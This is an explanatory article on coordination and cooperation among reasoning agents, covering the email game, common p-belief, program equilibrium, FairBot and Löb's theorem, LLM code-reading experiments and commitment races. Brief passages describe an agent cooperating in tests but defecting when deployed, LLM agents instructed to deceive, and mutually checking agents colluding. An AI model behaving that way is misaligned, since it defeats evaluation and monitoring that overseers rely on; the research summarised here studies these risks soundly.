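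Each message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. After the warning, agent 2 knows that the server is failing. After the first confirmation, agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows. Common knowledge needs every such layer, without end, but the exchange always stops somewhere. This turns out to matter a great deal:

1. If the server is healthy, agent 1 stays, because moving can't gain it anything.
2. Suppose agent 2 has received nothing. The server is healthy with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or 99.9%, so agent 2 stays.
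3. Suppose agent 1 has sent the warning and received no reply. Either the warning went missing, with probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that the warning went missing is therefore

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)e} = \frac{1}{2-e}$$

   which is 0.5025 when *e* = 0.01. In that case agent 2 has received nothing and stays. Moving is worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51 to agent 1, and staying is worth 0, so agent 1 stays.
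4. Suppose agent 2 has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, its confirmation went missing with probability 0.5025. Agent 1 is then in the position described in step 3 and stays, so agent 2 stays too.
5. The same reasoning applies to every later message.

Both agents therefore stay on the failing server, even after a hundred confirmations. They could also settle on moving every day, but then they would be wrong nine days in ten. The argument doesn't depend on failures being rare, since the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the two situations probabilities of 51% and 49%.

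### Why a better channel doesn't help

If only one message in a million were lost, the computers would send a million messages on average, but 1/(2 − *e*) would still be just over one half. A more reliable channel delivers more confirmations but barely improves the odds that an agent's last, unanswered message arrived, and each agent has to decide what to do at that point.

The agents would coordinate better without the confirmations, even though the confirmations give them more knowledge about each other. Suppose agent 1's computer sends one warning and agent 2's computer never replies. If agent 2 moves whenever a warning arrives, moving is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 to agent 1. Both then move in 99% of failures, and a more reliable channel would raise that percentage.

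This failure also requires the loss from moving alone to be larger than the gain from moving together. If the loss were 0.5 instead of 2, moving without a reply could give agent 1 an expected payoff of up to 0.25, and the argument would fail at step 3.

The result also depends on an agent losing nothing if it stays while the other moves. Suppose instead that both agents lost 2 when only one moved, as they might if they served the same owner, and that agent 2 moved whenever a warning arrived. If agent 1 received no reply, its expected payoff would be −0.51 from moving and −1.00 from staying, so it would move. Agents that fully share their losses can therefore coordinate despite the confirmations, although both staying put is still an equilibrium.

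Other changes to the game make less difference. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination can still fail when the timing of messages is more realistic, or when the game has more than two players, who meet in public but never all together.

### Almost common knowledge

The single warning works because it comes close enough to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines this closeness using common *p*-belief, where *p* is the required level of confidence. A fact is common 0.9-belief, for example, if each agent is at least 90% sure of it, at least 90% sure that the others are that sure too, and so on without end. With *p* = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

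In the server example, an agent expects to gain by moving if *q* − 2(1 − *q*) is above zero, where *q* is the probability that the other agent moves. This means *q* must be above 2/3. When a single warning arrives, agent 2 is certain that the server is failing, and agent 1 is 99% sure that agent 2 knows. Both also know how the channel works, so the failure is common 0.99-belief, well above the 2/3 threshold. With automatic confirmations, some agent in the chain always thinks its last message is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. The failure is therefore never common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half, however many confirmations arrive.

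The agents need to get closer to common knowledge when the penalty for a mistake is larger. If the penalty for moving alone were 200 instead of 2, each agent would need to be more than 99.5% sure that the other would move, and a channel that loses 1% of messages would no longer be reliable enough.

A public announcement avoids the chain altogether, because both agents hear it and each knows that the other heard it. Private messages can work nearly as well if they reach both agents in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator that informs both players, and finds that they can coordinate as long as few enough messages go missing. The limit depends on the payoffs. With those above and independent losses, it is one message in three. (A shared message board can also serve as a public announcement, but only if each agent can count on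 the other to read it.)

Agents that reason less deeply may also do better. Suppose agent 2 moves as soon as it gets a warning, and agent 1 moves as soon as it gets a confirmation. Both then move in 98% of failures (0.99²). Agents that wait for different numbers of confirmations would usually succeed too, because the exchange is normally long enough to satisfy both. The result seems so odd perhaps because few people would carry the argument through a hundred layers, and those who stopped after two or three would do better.

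### Programs that read each other

In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, even players with perfect models of each other both defect. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text before cooperating or defecting. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 1 each. If one submits anything else, the texts don't match and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

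Accurate prediction of the partner only partly explains this result. Changing A's program here also changes B's action, whereas in the ordinary game A can switch to defection without affecting what B does. Each program is a commitment that depends on the other program, and reading the code lets each side check the other's commitment. An agent that predicted its partner perfectly but couldn't commit in this way would still defect.

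Cooperation that depends on exact copies is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes its partner defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two developers with the same intentions would almost never write identical source code.

A more flexible program could run its partner's code to see what it will do. But if the partner does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with programs that in effect start by cooperating and then copy what the partner did "last round". One way is to give each simulation a small chance of stopping and cooperating. With a 10% chance, two such programs would go about ten levels deep on average, and the cooperation at the bottom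 would pass back up through every level. However, a program that always defects could exploit them 10% of the time.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proofs instead of simulations. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

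The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a proof of *P*, the search will find it and FairBot will cooperate. The system can prove this from the code, which is what Löb's theorem requires. So there is a proof of *P*, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

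The theorem can seem to turn a conditional statement into a fact. Its proof uses a sentence *Q* that means "if there is a proof of *Q*, then *P* is true". Arithmetic can express sentences like *Q* that refer to themselves, much as a program can contain its own text.

1. Suppose there is a proof of *Q*. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists. Combining this with *Q* gives a proof of *P*. So if there is a proof of *Q*, there is a proof of *P*.
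2. FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true. So if there is a proof of *Q*, then *P* is true.
3. Step 2 is *Q* itself, and the system has just proved it.
4. Since there is now a proof of *Q*, step 2 gives *P*.

The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, because it depends only on what the programs do. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 1.5 instead of 1. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger proof system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

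| Program | Exact copy of itself | Rewritten version of itself | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The action a program takes when it finds no proof can affect the outcome in unexpected ways. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, along with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By Löb's theorem, two copies of the mirror image defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. When the mirror image plays the FairBot version, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Duclaux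 and colleagues settled this last case, previously an open problem, with a computer-checked proof.

These results show what is possible in principle. Searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too much computation, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do instead of running them. Barasz and colleagues ask whether these results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet."

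### Seeing only part of the code

Real agents can rarely inspect all of a partner's internal workings, though they may be able to test it or know which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such partial access can remove the whole benefit. Suppose A can replace its cooperative program with one that defects but that B can't distinguish from the original. B's response stays the same, so A gains half a point by switching. If both players can always make such a switch, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, where both defect.

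Testing an agent has the same weakness. If the agent can tell a test from the real interaction, it can cooperate in every test and then defect in the real one. More information about a partner helps only if it reveals how the partner will behave in the real interaction.

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much eight programs could learn about each other. With more transparency, the programs could sustain more cooperation, and cooperation also spread more when successful programs became more common. There were a few exceptions at low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues warn that agents that should be checking each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

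### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read ordinary code, though without the certainty of a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked 12 models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative class names and 84% when all the names were random strings, so it was relying mainly on the logic of the code. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random.

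It is much easier to predict what a program does with such a simple partner than with another program that is reading it. So Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs for each other to read. Each pair wrote ten successive programs, and each agent could see the other's previous program before writing its next. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

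The agents told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. But this is only weak evidence for cooperation through transparency, because each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could sustain cooperation by copying its partner's last move, without reading any code. That seems to be what happened, since the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over. In a second game, collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always won.

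Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces code with short descriptions in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. An LLM reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Players value each extra unit less than the last, so receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs. Nine strategies each played every strategy, including themselves, in both roles:

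| Strategy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Share with anyone who would share with me | 59.1 |
| Share only with cooperators who don't share with exploiters | 59.0 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

Three LLMs from two companies agreed on nearly all of the 81 decisions. When the top strategy played against itself, both sharing and taking were consistent with its description, as they seem to be for two FairBots, and the LLM chose sharing. This shows that a capable reader can do informally what FairBot does by proof, at least when the descriptions are short and honest.

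However, the setup guaranteed that players were honest. The LLM carried out whatever each strategy described, so no player could publish a generous description and then take everything. A real-world agent could do that, and its partner would again face the problem of indistinguishable programs. The study is also a single-author preprint that tested a small set of strategies.

### Too many equilibria

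Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but other outcomes are also possible. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself even if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 0. If A always cooperates and B cooperates 40% of the time, A gets 0.1 on average and B gets 1.3. This can be an equilibrium because if A refuses, B's program defects every time and A gets 0.

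According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, a similar range of equilibria exists even when programs lose payoff for the time they spend computing. Letting programs prove facts about each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach either. Barasz and colleagues note that in other games, the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem. For example, two robots at a doorway could read all of each other's code and still need a way to decide which goes first.

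Competition between programs may narrow the set of equilibria they reach. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among their eight programs, with full, partial and no cooperation. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation. With a different set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

Cooperators can still disagree about whom to punish, as they did in Glass's game. Starting from random mixtures of the nine strategies, about 80% of populations ended with strategies that took from unconditional sharers, who then died out. The other 20% ended with strategies that protected unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who exploited them. A newcomer who behaved well by the standards of one kind of population could face punishment in the other kind.

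### The advantage of committing first

If several equilibria are possible, an agent may gain by committing to its favourite before its partner does. Suppose A publishes a program that cooperates 40% of the time with anyone who always cooperates, and defects against everyone else. After reading the program, B always cooperates, because that earns it 0.1 and anything else earns at most 0. A then gets 1.3, instead of the 1 it would get if both always cooperated.

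B would have done better by committing first to a program that defects against any program offering less than full cooperation. A would then have read B's program and offered full cooperation. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other. Researchers call this a commitment race. If both publish A's program at the same time, neither faces a program that always cooperates, so both defect and get 0.

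In a race like this, an agent that reads carefully and responds sensibly is at a disadvantage, because its partner can count on it to give in. The agent that commits earliest may win, even though it commits when it knows least about its partner and about what would happen if their commitments clashed. If everyone must submit programs at the same time, no one can go first, but each player can still gamble that the other will submit a program that gives in.

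### Agents that can't fully predict each other

There are also limits to how well two agents can predict each other, because acting on a prediction gives the other agent something new to respond to, which can make the prediction wrong. Suppose A wins a point by matching B's choice, and B wins a point by choosing differently. If A predicts that B will choose left, A chooses left. But if B can work out A's prediction, B chooses right. The game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately.

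Reading an agent's source code doesn't always let another agent prove what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A proof that it defects would make it cooperate, so in a reliable proof system no such proof can exist within the program's search limit. The search therefore fails and the program defects, but an agent with the same search limit can't prove that it will, even if it can read all the code.

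Learning from experience has a related difficulty, known as the grain-of-truth problem. The standard guarantee that two learners will learn to predict each other holds only if each starts by giving some probability to the strategy the other is using. Suppose an agent considers a thousand simple strategies and chooses the best response to what it has learned about them. Its own strategy is usually more complicated than any of the thousand, so the strategy of a partner built the same way won't be on its list. Adding more strategies to the list makes both agents more complicated again. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents had this problem on a small scale, because when two of them met, neither was using any of the fixed depths of reasoning that the other considered.
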